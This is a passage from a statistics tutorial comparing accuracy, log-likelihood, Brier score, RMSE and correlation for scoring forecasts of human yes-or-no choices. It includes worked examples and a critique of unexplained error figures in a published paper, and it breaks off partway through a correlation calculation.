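Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024 to find out how researchers evaluate models of yes-or-no outcomes. Among the relevant papers, 55.8 per cent reported accuracy at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 61.3 per cent at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and 33.6 per cent at a conference on machine learning for health. Papers at the health conference most often reported the *area under the ROC curve* (78.8 per cent), which is the probability that a model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. Fewer than 15 per cent of papers reported strictly proper scores such as the Brier score.

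A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the papers and recorded which measures they used. A stronger model checked the papers that included binary classifiers, and its results supported the main findings. The researchers also checked a handful themselves and found that the use of accuracy had been recorded reliably. The percentages may be somewhat off, but probably not by enough to change the overall picture. However, the survey covers only machine learning, and habits may be different in psychology and economics.

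The best argument for accuracy is that a reader with no statistical training can understand what it means for a model to predict 86 choices in 100 correctly. Nay and Vorobeychik call the log-likelihood the more appropriate measure for probabilistic forecasts but concede that it is less intuitive. In their results, the same model's log-likelihood for later periods is −1,624, which means little to anyone who doesn't know how many choices went into it or what the other models scored.

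Accuracy also lets researchers compare a model with a forecaster who gives no probabilities, such as a person who watches a game and guesses each player's next move. Both are good reasons to report accuracy, but weaker reasons to choose a model by it, since a modeller can use a strictly proper score to choose the model and still report how many calls it got right.

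## Log-likelihood: scoring the probability itself

Unlike accuracy, the log-likelihood depends on the exact probability that a model assigned to each choice. Most researchers also maximise it when they fit a model, so they often use it both to set the parameters on one set of choices and to score the fitted model on another.

### The formula and the reason for logarithms

For n choices with forecasts $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the log-likelihood is

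$$\ln L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

If the person takes option 1, y is 1 and the forecast adds ln p to the sum. If the person takes option 2, y is 0 and the forecast adds ln(1 − p). A forecast of 0.99 adds −0.01 when the person takes option 1 and −4.61 when the person takes option 2. For a forecast of 0.51, the corresponding values are −0.67 and −0.71.

To find the probability that a model gave to a whole set of choices, we multiply the probabilities it gave to each of them. This product is called the *likelihood*, and it shrinks quickly as the number of choices grows. If a model gives 0.7 to each of 3,000 choices, the likelihood is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, we can add the logarithms instead, which gives −1,070.

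Next-choice forecasts can be multiplied even if the choices aren't independent. The probability of two choices in a row is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and a next-choice forecast already takes the first choice into account. If the forecasts are simulated rates from a whole run, the sum of their logs is no longer the model's log probability for the full sequence, though it still works as a score for single choices.

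McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* treats each term as the amount of information that the outcome brings, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/2 gains one bit whatever happens, because the probability of the actual outcome doubles to 1. A forecaster who says 1/4 gains two bits if it rains and about 0.415 bits if it stays dry. A good forecaster has little left to learn from the outcome, so fewer bits are better. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so one bit becomes 0.693.

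Meteorologists call the negative of the log score the ignorance score, and machine-learning papers usually call it log loss or cross-entropy. Statisticians often report the *deviance*, which is −2 times the log-likelihood. Papers can differ in the sign, the base of the logarithm and whether they divide by the number of choices, so these need checking before figures are compared.

### The constructed example

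In the first period, Model A forecasts 0.65, and 95 people take option 1 while five take option 2. The contribution of that period is 95 ln 0.65 + 5 ln 0.35 = −46.2. The same calculation for every period and model gives:

| Period | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −46.2 | −29.2 | −24.0 | −∞ |
| 2 | −79.5 | −62.5 | −138.9 | −61.1 |
| 3 | −86.5 | −69.7 | −184.8 | −69.7 |
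| 4 | −98.4 | −67.8 | −184.8 | −67.3 |
| Log-likelihood | −310.6 | −229.3 | −532.5 | −∞ |
| Log score (per choice) | −0.776 | −0.573 | −1.331 | −∞ |

Model B has the best log-likelihood. Model C, which had the highest accuracy, ranks third because it gave a probability of only 0.01 to the choices of 115 people. Each of those choices adds 4.61 to its total loss, and together they account for nearly all of it.

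Model D is at least as good as Model B in each of the last three periods. But it assigned zero probability to the choices that five people made in the first period. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Model D's total log-likelihood is minus infinity, however well it predicts the other choices.

Model B's total log-likelihood exceeds Model A's by 81.3, so Model B gave this set of choices a probability e^81.3 (about 2 × 10³⁵) times as high. The ratio is this large because it compounds over 400 choices, with an average factor of only 1.23 per choice.

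### What the expected loss is made of

Let q be the true probability of option 1, and call the negative of the log score the loss. The expected loss of a forecast p is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

Adding and subtracting the loss of the honest forecast, p = q, splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{\text{entropy of }q}\;+\;\underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{divergence of }p\text{ from }q}.$$

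The first part, the *entropy*, does not depend on p. It is the loss that remains even for someone who knows the true probability, q. Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, describe it as a measure of how random the outcome is. Entropy is highest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.61 when q is 0.7 and 0.20 when q is 0.95.

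The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra loss from forecasting p when the truth is q. The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss is therefore smallest at p = q and nowhere else, so the divergence is zero for the honest forecast and positive for every other. This proves that the log score is strictly proper.

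The denominator of the slope shrinks near 0 and 1, so the same error lowers the expected log-likelihood more there. Compared with forecasting the true probability, a forecast that is 0.10 too high lowers it by 0.02 per choice if the true probability is 0.50 and the forecast is 0.60, but by 0.17 if they are 0.89 and 0.99.

The score also penalizes overconfidence more than caution. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that if the true probability is above one half, the score always penalizes overestimating it more than underestimating it by the same amount. With a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.154, while a forecast of 0.5 has a divergence of only 0.082. A cautious forecast can even score better than an overconfident one that is closer to the true probability. For example, 0.52 is further from 0.7 than 0.85 is, but its divergence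 is slightly smaller (0.067 against 0.072).

Nobody knows the true probabilities in real data, but we can make a similar split using the frequencies that followed each forecast. Bröcker and Bach call the average divergence of the forecasts from these frequencies *reliability*, a measure of calibration. Model B's forecast was much better in the fourth period than in the first, but its loss per choice was higher, at 0.678 compared with 0.292, because the fourth period was much harder to predict. If we take the observed rates of 95 and 40 per cent as the true probabilities, the entropy is 0.199 in the first period and 0.673 in the fourth, while the divergence is 0.094 in the first and 0.005 in the fourth.

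### Fitting and scoring with the same quantity

Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameter values that maximise the log-likelihood of the training data. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, this is the same as minimising the average log loss. For example, suppose a model gives every choice the same forecast c, and 265 of 400 people took option 1. The log-likelihood is 265 ln c + 135 ln(1 − c). Its slope, 265/c − 135/(1 − c), is zero when c = 265/400 = 0.6625, so the best-fitting constant is the observed rate.

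For large samples, we can say roughly by how much the training log-likelihood flatters a model. With k adjustable parameters, the log-likelihood is on average about k points higher on the training data than on a new sample of the same size. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) corrects for this. It is

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,$$

and lower values are better. An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises the training log-likelihood by more than one point.

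The correction is an approximation that works only when there are many more choices than parameters. In Binz and Schulz's comparison of text encodings, the word-fragment version led by about 162,500 points on the training data but had about 1.74 million more parameters, so a penalty of one point per parameter would have reversed the ranking. But there were only about four choices per parameter, so the size of that penalty means very little.

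Held-out log-likelihoods need no such penalty because the parameters were not fitted to the held-out choices. If a model used its extra parameters to fit chance patterns, its held-out score is already lower, and subtracting k would penalize it twice. Nay and Vorobeychik scored every model on held-out game structures, so we can compare the log-likelihoods directly even though the models differ in size. Held-out scoring protects less against overfitting if a researcher tries many models on the same held-out choices and reports the best one, because which model scores best then depends partly on chance.

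### Turning a total into a typical probability

Two steps make a log-likelihood total readable:

1. Divide the total by the number of choices to get the log score.
2. Raise e to the power of the log score.

The result is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices people made, which we can call the model's typical probability. It is not the share of choices the model predicted correctly. The typical probability is 0.46 for Model A, 0.56 for Model B, 0.26 for Model C and zero for Model D. A few very low probabilities lower it sharply. For example, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, although their ordinary average is 0.5.

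Nay and Vorobeychik's table reports each log-likelihood as a mean over the thirty game structures. Their data contain 32,614 first-period choices and 135,772 later choices, or about 1,087 and 4,526 per structure. Dividing the reported log-likelihoods by these counts gives the log-likelihood per choice. In the table below, the totals are the published values, and the other columns are derived from them.

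| Model | First period: mean total | Per choice | Typical probability | Later periods: mean total | Per choice | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −656 | −0.603 | 0.55 | −1,624 | −0.359 | 0.70 |
| Static-only | −668 | −0.614 | 0.54 | −2,945 | −0.651 | 0.52 |
| Dynamic-only | −846 | −0.778 | 0.46 | −1,726 | −0.381 | 0.68 |
| fEWA | −748 | −0.688 | 0.50 | −3,108 | −0.687 | 0.50 |
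| Baseline | −761 | −0.700 | 0.50 | −3,146 | −0.695 | 0.50 |

The conversion assumes that each published value is an average of thirty totals, which the numbers support. If −656 were the total for all 32,614 opening moves, the full model's typical probability would be 0.98, which is impossible for a model that predicts only 68 per cent of them correctly.

Dividing a mean total by a mean count gives the same answer as dividing the grand total by the number of choices. The converted figures therefore weight every choice equally, whereas the accuracies in the same published table weight every game structure equally. Because log-likelihoods add, we can also combine the two parts of the data exactly, which we could do only roughly for accuracy. Over all 168,386 choices, the full model's log score is −0.406 and its typical probability is 0.67.

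The dynamic-only model does worse on opening moves than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would score −0.693, because it treats its randomly generated previous moves as evidence of what each player will do. Suppose that half of all players cooperate at first and that the invented history moves the forecast to 0.7 or 0.3 at random. The expected log score is then ½ ln 0.7 + ½ ln 0.3 = −0.780. The real model also had information about the rules of the game, which helps to explain its 57 per cent accuracy, but its unfounded confidence lowered its log score by more than that information raised it.

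This problem can also arise without random drawing. Nay and Vorobeychik also tried assuming that both players had cooperated before the game began, and they report qualitatively the same results. A better repair would be to compute the forecast under each possible history and average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the simplified case, averaging 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.5, which scores the same as the coin flip. Averaging first cannot lower the expected score, because the logarithm of an average is at least as high as the average of the logarithms.

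### Forecasts of zero

A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 risks an infinite loss, and evaluators usually remove the risk before they compute the score. The simplest method is *clipping*. The evaluator picks a small limit ε, raises every forecast below ε to ε, and lowers every forecast above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. This looks like a technical detail, but in the constructed example it decides the ranking:

| Limit ε | Model D's first forecast becomes | Model D's log score | Model D's rank |
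|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.555 | First |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −0.582 | Second, behind B |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999999 | −0.668 | Second, behind B |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost exactly 1 | −0.927 | Third, behind B and A |

None of these limits changes the scores of the other three models. Model D beats Model B if the limit is above about 0.002 and loses if it is below. Each tenfold cut in the limit lowers Model D's score by another 2.3 points for each of the five people, or about 0.03 per choice. An evaluator who chose the limit after seeing the results could therefore pick the winner. The evaluator should fix the limit in advance, apply it to every model and report it. If any forecasts reach the limit, the evaluator should also check whether the ranking stays the same with a different value.

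The other common method is to mix in a small error rate. If people choose at random in a share ε of cases and otherwise behave as the model predicts, the forecast becomes

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With ε = 0.02, Model D's forecast of 1.00 becomes 0.99 and its log score is again −0.555. Mixing moves all forecasts slightly towards 0.5, whereas clipping moves only the extreme ones. The main advantage of mixing is that the error rate describes something real, since people sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention. The researcher can therefore estimate it from the training data along with the other parameters, instead of picking a number. If the training data contain no such slips, the estimate may be zero, which would leave forecasts of 0 and 1 unchanged, so it is wise to set a minimum as well.

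A predicted probability of zero can come from counting a small number of runs. If a researcher simulates 32 runs and all 32 cooperate, the estimated probability of cooperating is 1.00 and the other choice gets zero. A model whose real probability of cooperating is 0.97 would produce this result more than a third of the time. Adding one imaginary run of each kind changes the estimate to 33/34, or 0.97, which avoids treating a small sample as a certainty, though using more runs is better still.

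### Is the unlimited penalty a virtue or a fault?

Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952, and mention that it can be interpreted in terms of gambling returns. This interpretation makes the infinite penalty easier to understand. Suppose a gambler bets on each choice at even odds, always splitting all of their money between the two options in proportion to a model's forecasts. Each choice then multiplies the money by twice the probability that the model gave to the option taken. In the constructed example, a gambler who follows Model B gains an average of about 13 per cent per choice, and one who follows Model A loses about 8 per cent. A gambler who follows Model D loses everything as soon as one person takes option 2 in the first period, and has nothing left to bet on later choices.

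Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, argued for using squared error rather than log-likelihood to compare rival probabilistic theories in experiments. In a passage that McCutcheon quotes, Selten objects that the logarithmic rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to assign zero probability to something that is merely extremely improbable. This is a serious problem for comparing theories, because a theory that wrongly rules out one choice in 100,000 gets the same score, minus infinity, as a theory that wrongly rules out half of them.

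McCutcheon finds the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero reasonable. Someone who really gave an event zero probability would bet against it at any odds, and would keep betting and losing however often it happened. Any probability above zero gets a finite and fairly moderate penalty. If an event happens after a forecast of one in a trillion, the loss is about 40 bits, the same as the total for forty coin tosses forecast at 0.5.

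Selten also complains that the score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. A theory rarely gives good reasons to put a probability at 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet that difference can decide which theory scores better. Suppose one person in 1,000 takes an unusual option, and two theories give it these two probabilities. Their expected losses per choice differ by only 0.0115, but over 10,000 choices this adds up to 115 points, all from about ten people. McCutcheon replies that such differences hardly matter on average when an outcome is rare and the forecasts are even modestly realistic. That is true of the loss per choice, but both theories here are far from realistic, and a researcher who compares totals could still wrongly conclude from the gap that one theory predicts better in general.

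A further objection concerns symmetry. Selten wanted the expected loss from forecasting r when the truth is p to equal the loss from forecasting p when the truth is r. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that the logarithmic rule fails this test. Forecasting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 adds 0.154 to the expected loss, while the reverse adds 0.116. This asymmetry does not seem to be a flaw, because the first forecast is overconfident and exposes the forecaster to a larger loss if the less likely outcome occurs.

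One well-known argument for the logarithmic rule is weak for single binary choices. With three or more options, the rule is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the option the person chose. With two options, that probability determines the other, so every score has this property, which is consistent with Bickel's statement of the result.

The better argument, from McCutcheon, is that a forecaster's score on several independent outcomes should improve whenever the probability given to all of them together rises. If two outcomes that occurred were given probabilities of 0.09 and 0.11, their joint probability is 0.0099. Giving each 0.10 makes it 0.0100, so the second pair of forecasts should score better. Adding logarithms always preserves this ordering, because the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability. Bickel makes the related point that the logarithmic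 rule is the only one that agrees with *Bayes factors*, the likelihood ratios that measure how far the data should shift our confidence from one model to another.

For human choices, the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. A forecast of exactly zero is almost never believable, since people make slips, and researchers who state a theory's error rate before the test avoid the infinite penalty. Selten's worry about rare choices still applies. To check for it, a researcher can list the choices with the largest losses and see how much of the gap between two models depends on them. With a limit of 10⁻⁶, for example, Model D trails Model B by 38 points overall and loses 69 points on the five people who took option 2 in the first period.

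## RMSE: on single choices and on averages

Squared error avoids the infinite penalty, because a forecast between 0 and 1 cannot differ from an outcome by more than 1. Researchers usually report the square root of its mean, RMSE. For Model D in the constructed example, RMSE on single choices is seven times RMSE on averages.

### Two calculations with one name

On n single choices, the formula is

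$$\text{RMSE on single choices}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2}.$$

The mean under the square root is the Brier score. It is 0 if every forecast was certain and right, 1 if every forecast was certain and wrong, and 0.25 if every forecast was 0.5.

For RMSE on averages, the evaluator first works out a predicted rate m and an observed rate o for each of G groups or periods, and only then takes differences:

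$$\text{RMSE on averages}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(m_g-o_g)^2}.$$

The predicted rate is the average forecast in the group or, in a whole run, the share of simulated choices that went to option 1.

The Brier score has two definitions. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, and *Calibration in Context* (2026) still defines the score that way. With two options, the errors for both options are the same size, so the sum is twice the score used here and a constant forecast of 0.5 gets 0.50.

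RMSE on averages is common in research on games. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* uses RMSE, under the name root mean squared deviation, to compare the predicted and observed proportions of five outcomes in each round. It was 0.09 on the data used to fit the model and 0.19 across 16 new conditions. A reader who mistook 0.19 for an error on single yes-or-no choices would think the model predicted them almost perfectly. To score 0.19 on such choices, a calibrated model would need to give one option a probability of about 0.96 every time.

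### How the two are connected

Suppose a model gives the same forecast p to everyone in a group, and a share o of them take option 1. The squared error is (1 − p)² for those people and p² for the rest, so its mean is

$$o(1-p)^2+(1-o)p^2=p^2-2po+o.$$

Adding and subtracting o² gives

$$\text{mean of }(p-y)^2=(p-o)^2+o(1-o).$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted rate. The second, o(1 − o), measures how much people in the group differed from one another. It depends only on their choices, so it is the same for every model.

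In the constructed example, o(1 − o) is 0.0475, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.24 in the four periods, with a mean of 0.1844. The other figures are also means over the periods, and the last digits are rounded:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the rate | 0.0900 | 0.0109 | 0.0975 | 0.0037 |
| Variation among people | 0.1844 | 0.1844 | 0.1844 | 0.1844 |
| Brier score | 0.2744 | 0.1953 | 0.2819 | 0.1880 |
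| RMSE on averages | 0.300 | 0.104 | 0.312 | 0.060 |
| RMSE on single choices | 0.524 | 0.442 | 0.531 | 0.434 |

Model D has the lowest RMSE on both single choices and averages. The whole ranking is the same, because moving from averages to single choices raises each model's mean squared error by the same amount. But the worst model's RMSE is five times the best model's on averages, and only 22 per cent higher on single choices.

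A model that predicted every rate exactly would still have an RMSE of √0.1844, or 0.429, on single choices. Missing every rate by 0.05 would raise this only to 0.432, and missing every rate by 0.10 only to 0.441. A gap between two models in the second decimal place of RMSE can therefore reflect a large difference in how well they predict the rates.

Scores also bunch together in real comparisons. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, had language models forecast 1,367 real-world events, and the Brier scores fell between about 0.18 and 0.22. They point out that a forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of 0.6 still has an expected score of 0.24. They also warn that raw Brier scores can mislead, because an event that is hard to predict a week ahead may be almost settled a few hours before the outcome is known.

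A model can capture variation among people if it gives them different forecasts. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in the last period had taken option 1 the time before. Of these, 35 took it again, and 5 of the other 50 took it, which makes 40 in all. A forecast of 0.40 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.24. Forecasts of 0.70 for the first group and 0.10 for the second lower the score to 0.15. If a model swaps those two forecasts, its score is 0.51, worse than a coin flip. Yet all three sets of forecasts predict an overall rate of exactly 0.40, so their RMSE on averages is zero.

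### What squared error forgives

If we replace the observed rate o with the true probability q, the same formula gives the expected Brier score of a single forecast, (p − q)² + q(1 − q). An error of 0.10 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whether the forecast is too high or too low and whether q is 0.50 or 0.89. Selten wanted this symmetry. The same error lowers the expected log-likelihood much more near 0 or 1 than near 0.50.

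This explains how Model D can win on RMSE despite a log-likelihood of minus infinity. The five people who took option 2 in the first period each add one point to Model D's total squared error, which is 75.2 over 400 choices, compared with 78.1 for Model B.

The same tolerance makes the Brier score a poor measure of forecasts for rare choices. If one person in 1,000 takes an option and a model predicts one in 100, the forecast is ten times too high, but it raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00008 per choice compared with a forecast of the true rate. A researcher who cares about such choices should also look at the log-likelihood.

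### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The same algebra can show why a Brier score is good or bad. Instead of grouping choices by period, put all the choices with the same forecast together. Let $w_k$ be the share of choices that received the forecast $p_k$, let $o_k$ be the rate at which those people took option 1, and let $\bar o$ be the overall rate. Then, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step,

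$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The calibration term is zero if every forecast matches the observed rate among the cases that received it, so lower is better. *Resolution* is higher if groups of people given different forecasts behave differently. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall rate, so it is the same for every model on the same data. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to Allan Murphy (1973).

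Model C makes a convenient worked case because it uses only two forecasts:

1. It gave 0.99 to 300 choices, of which 225 went to option 1, a rate of 0.75. It gave 0.01 to 100 choices, and the rate there was 0.40.
2. Calibration is 0.75 × (0.99 − 0.75)² + 0.25 × (0.01 − 0.40)² = 0.0812.
3. The overall rate is 0.6625, so resolution is 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.6625)² + 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.6625)² = 0.0230.
4. Uncertainty is 0.6625 × 0.3375 = 0.2236.
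5. The Brier score is 0.0812 − 0.0230 + 0.2236, or 0.282 to three places, as before.

Models A, B and D each give a different forecast in each period, so their groups are the periods. All three have a resolution of 0.0392. They differ only in calibration, which is 0.0900 for A, 0.0109 for B and 0.0037 for D.

Models A and C have almost the same Brier score, but correcting their forecasts would improve Model A more. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) calls uncertainty minus resolution *refinement*, which equals the lowest Brier score obtainable by replacing each forecast value with a better number. Adding 0.30 to all of Model A's forecasts would lower its score from 0.274 to 0.184. Replacing Model C's forecasts with the best possible values, 0.75 and 0.40, would lower its score only to 0.201, because it gives the same forecast in three periods whose rates range from 0.60 to 0.95.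 These corrections are based on the choices being scored, so a researcher would have to estimate them on other data before claiming the improvement.

The names of the terms vary. Many authors call the calibration term "reliability", although a high value means an unreliable forecast. *Calibration in Context* calls calibration and resolution "miscalibration" and "discrimination", respectively. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses "sharpness" for what Foster and Hart call "refinement". Gneiting and Raftery meant something else by "sharpness".

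Models such as logistic regression may give nearly every choice its own forecast. Each group then contains a single choice, whose observed rate is 0 or 1, and the calibration term equals the entire Brier score. Evaluators therefore bin similar forecasts, for example from 0.60 to 0.70, but the result depends on where they draw the boundaries. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) avoids fixed bins by fitting a curve that never falls as the forecast rises, and warns that this fit can look too good in small samples.

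It also advises against pooling the terms across data sets, because uncertainty changes with the overall rate. The warning applies to Nay and Vorobeychik's thirty game structures. Uncertainty is 0.09 in the game where players cooperated 10 per cent of the time and 0.25 in one where they cooperated 49 per cent of the time. A model can therefore have a much lower Brier score in the first game without having learned more about its players.

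### Sampling noise in the observed rates

Averaging removes most, but not all, of the variation among people. If n people choose independently and each has a true probability q of taking option 1, the observed rate has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), which we can estimate by substituting the observed rate o for q. When the rate is 0.5, the standard error is 0.158 for 10 people, 0.050 for 100 and 0.016 for 1,000. A model that predicted the true probability exactly would still differ from the observed rate by about that much.

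RMSE on averages ignores this if it counts every group equally. Suppose 7 out of 10 people take option 1 in one experiment and 500 out of 1,000 in another:

| | Forecast, 10 people (observed 0.70) | Forecast, 1,000 people (observed 0.50) | RMSE, groups equal | RMSE, weighted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.141 | 0.020 |
| Model Y | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.071 | 0.100 |

Model Y has half the RMSE of Model X when the groups count equally. But Model X misses only once, by two people out of ten, and if its forecast of 0.50 were exactly right, a miss at least that large would occur about a third of the time. Model Y's miss in the large experiment is more than six standard errors, which chance cannot explain. Weighting each squared error by the number of people gives Model X the lower RMSE.

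The problem can be severe in repeated games of random length. In some of the games that Nay and Vorobeychik used, each period had a 50 per cent chance of being the last. They cut these series off at the seventh period because there was too little data for an eighth. Only about one in 64 of these interactions reaches the seventh period, so the standard error of the rate there should be around eight times that in the first period. Their statistical tests still weight all 212 squared errors equally.

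Weighting also has a drawback, since one very large experiment can dominate the result, as it can for accuracy. Alternatively, one can weight the groups equally and subtract the expected noise, o(1 − o)/(n − 1), from each squared error before averaging. In the constructed example, this lowers Model D's RMSE on averages from 0.060 to 0.042 and Model B's from 0.104 to 0.095. The correction removes the upward bias that small groups cause, though their rates remain noisy.

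Both remedies assume independent choices. If 50 people choose 20 times each and tend to repeat themselves, their 1,000 choices carry much less information than 1,000 choices by different people. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two choices by the same person, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 choices are only as informative as about 95 independent ones.

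### Combining RMSEs from several groups

Brier scores can be averaged across groups of choices, but RMSEs can't, because the square root is taken after averaging. If two groups are of equal size, and Model X has RMSEs of 0.10 and 0.50 while Model Y has 0.32 in both, Model X has the lower average, 0.30 against 0.32. But its RMSE over all the choices together is √((0.01 + 0.25)/2) = 0.36, which is higher than Model Y's 0.32. Averaging the groups' RMSEs understates the overall error whenever those RMSEs differ.

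To combine published RMSEs on single choices:

1. Square each one.
2. Multiply it by the number of choices in its group.
3. Add up the results and divide by the total number of choices.
4. Take the square root.

For RMSEs on averages, the numbers in steps 2 and 3 are how many rates went into each RMSE, unless the author weighted the rates. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) also weights groups by size when it splits a Brier score into calibration and refinement. An evaluator can instead count every group equally, as Yang and colleagues do when they average Brier scores within each event and then across events, but this averaging also has to come before taking the root.

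RMSE also depends on how much an author averaged the data beforehand, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Model C has an RMSE of 0.312 by period, but its average forecast over the four periods is 0.745, only 0.083 above the overall rate of 0.6625. Model A's forecasts are too low in every period, so averaging doesn't reduce its error, which is still 0.300. All five of Nay and Vorobeychik's models also have a lower RMSE on the average rates of the thirty games than on the rates by period, but this doesn't show that they are better at predicting whole games.

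### Checking a reported number: 0.12 against 0.75

These distinctions help when a paper leaves its error measure undefined, as Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022) do in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*. They trained a small neural network on data from the same collection of 168,386 choices that Nay and Vorobeychik used. They compared it with a logistic regression based on Nay and Vorobeychik's and with an autoregression, which predicts the next action from a weighted sum of earlier ones. They report mean squared errors of 0.12 for the network, 0.18 for the autoregression and 0.75 for the logistic regression. Their 2020 preprint, revised in April 2022, has the same figures.

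The 0.75 is suspiciously high, because a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Lin and colleagues took the network's more probable action as its prediction. When every prediction is 0 or 1, the mean squared error equals the error rate, so the network would be wrong 12 per cent of the time and the logistic regression 75 per cent. Reversing each of the logistic regression's predictions would then reduce its error rate to 25 per cent.

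Scoring the logistic regression's probabilities instead of its binary predictions would barely help. A probability on the correct side of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, and one on the wrong side has a squared error of at most 1. For the mean squared error to reach 0.75, at least two thirds of the probabilities must have been on the wrong side.

Nay and Vorobeychik's own model correctly predicted 86 per cent of choices after the first period, which corresponds to a squared error of about 0.14. They tested it on games not used in training. Lin and colleagues split their sequences at random, so the same games could appear in training and testing, which should make prediction easier. They also used only sequences with a full history of nine actions, but that alone seems unlikely to raise the error from 0.14 to 0.75.

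They coded each action as a pair of numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so a wrong prediction gets both numbers wrong. Perhaps they summed the two errors, in which case the error rates would be 6 per cent for the network and 37.5 per cent for the logistic regression. These rates are less strange, but rescaling both models' errors by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between them. If the logistic regression were wrong 14 per cent of the time, the network would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

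The figures do not look like errors on averages either. A mean squared error of 0.75 would put the predicted cooperation rate off by about 0.87, yet Lin and colleagues report that the logistic regression came closer to the human rate than the autoregression did. They explain that a model can match the group's rate while getting individuals wrong, as in the example with the two halves reversed. However, if binary predictions have the right cooperation rate a but are unrelated to what the players do, they are wrong in a share 2a(1 − a) of cases, which is never more than half. An error rate of 75 per cent therefore requires predictions that tend to be the opposite of what the players do.

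One possible cause is a coding error in which 1 stands for cooperation in the predictions and for defection in the outcomes. An error rate of 25 per cent would then appear as 75 per cent. One hint of this in the paper is that the logistic regression's error was largest around the fourth or fifth round, where the errors of the other two models were smallest. But this is a guess, and a different mistake could produce the same pattern.

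The network's error on a second task is also puzzling. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people repeatedly choose from four decks of cards, and the network's mean squared error was 0.011. If each prediction named a single deck and the mean was taken over all four decks, the network would have predicted about 98 per cent of people's choices correctly. That is very hard to believe, because people explore several decks in this task. The error may therefore have been computed after some averaging, although the paper describes it as an error on individual actions.

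The size of the test data is uncertain too. The paper describes 8,257 sequences of nine actions "each for both players". If none overlap, that makes 148,626 choices and leaves little more than one period for each of the other interactions in Nay and Vorobeychik's data. More likely, each sequence covers one player or some sequences overlap. If they overlap, a random split could put parts of the same interaction in both the training and test sets, which would make a flexible model look better than it is.

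The paper gives no formula for the error, so readers have to look in the code to see how it was computed. Lin (2020), in *Code for our PLOS ONE paper*, provides scripts for all three models and states that they reproduce the results. Someone checking them should find out whether the logistic regression returns a probability or a yes-or-no prediction, whether its predictions and the outcomes code cooperation the same way, and what the mean is taken over. Scoring a constant forecast of 0.5 with the same script would also help, because the result would show the scale of the error. The network may well predict better than the logistic regression, but until someone has made these checks, 0.75 is not a usable estimate of how badly Nay and Vorobeychik's approach performs.

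## Correlation: matching the shape of a time series

Correlation measures whether predicted and observed rates rise and fall together, regardless of how far apart they are. The WMO's guide to checking weather forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, therefore lists association, which correlation measures, separately from accuracy. Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened.

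### The calculation

For G periods or groups with predicted rates $m_g$ and observed rates $o_g$, whose means are $\bar m$ and $\bar o$, Pearson's r is

$$r=\frac{\sum_g (m_g-\bar m)(o_g-\bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_g (m_g-\bar m)^2\;\sum_g (o_g-\bar o)^2}}.$$

For Model D in the constructed example, the calculation goes as follows:

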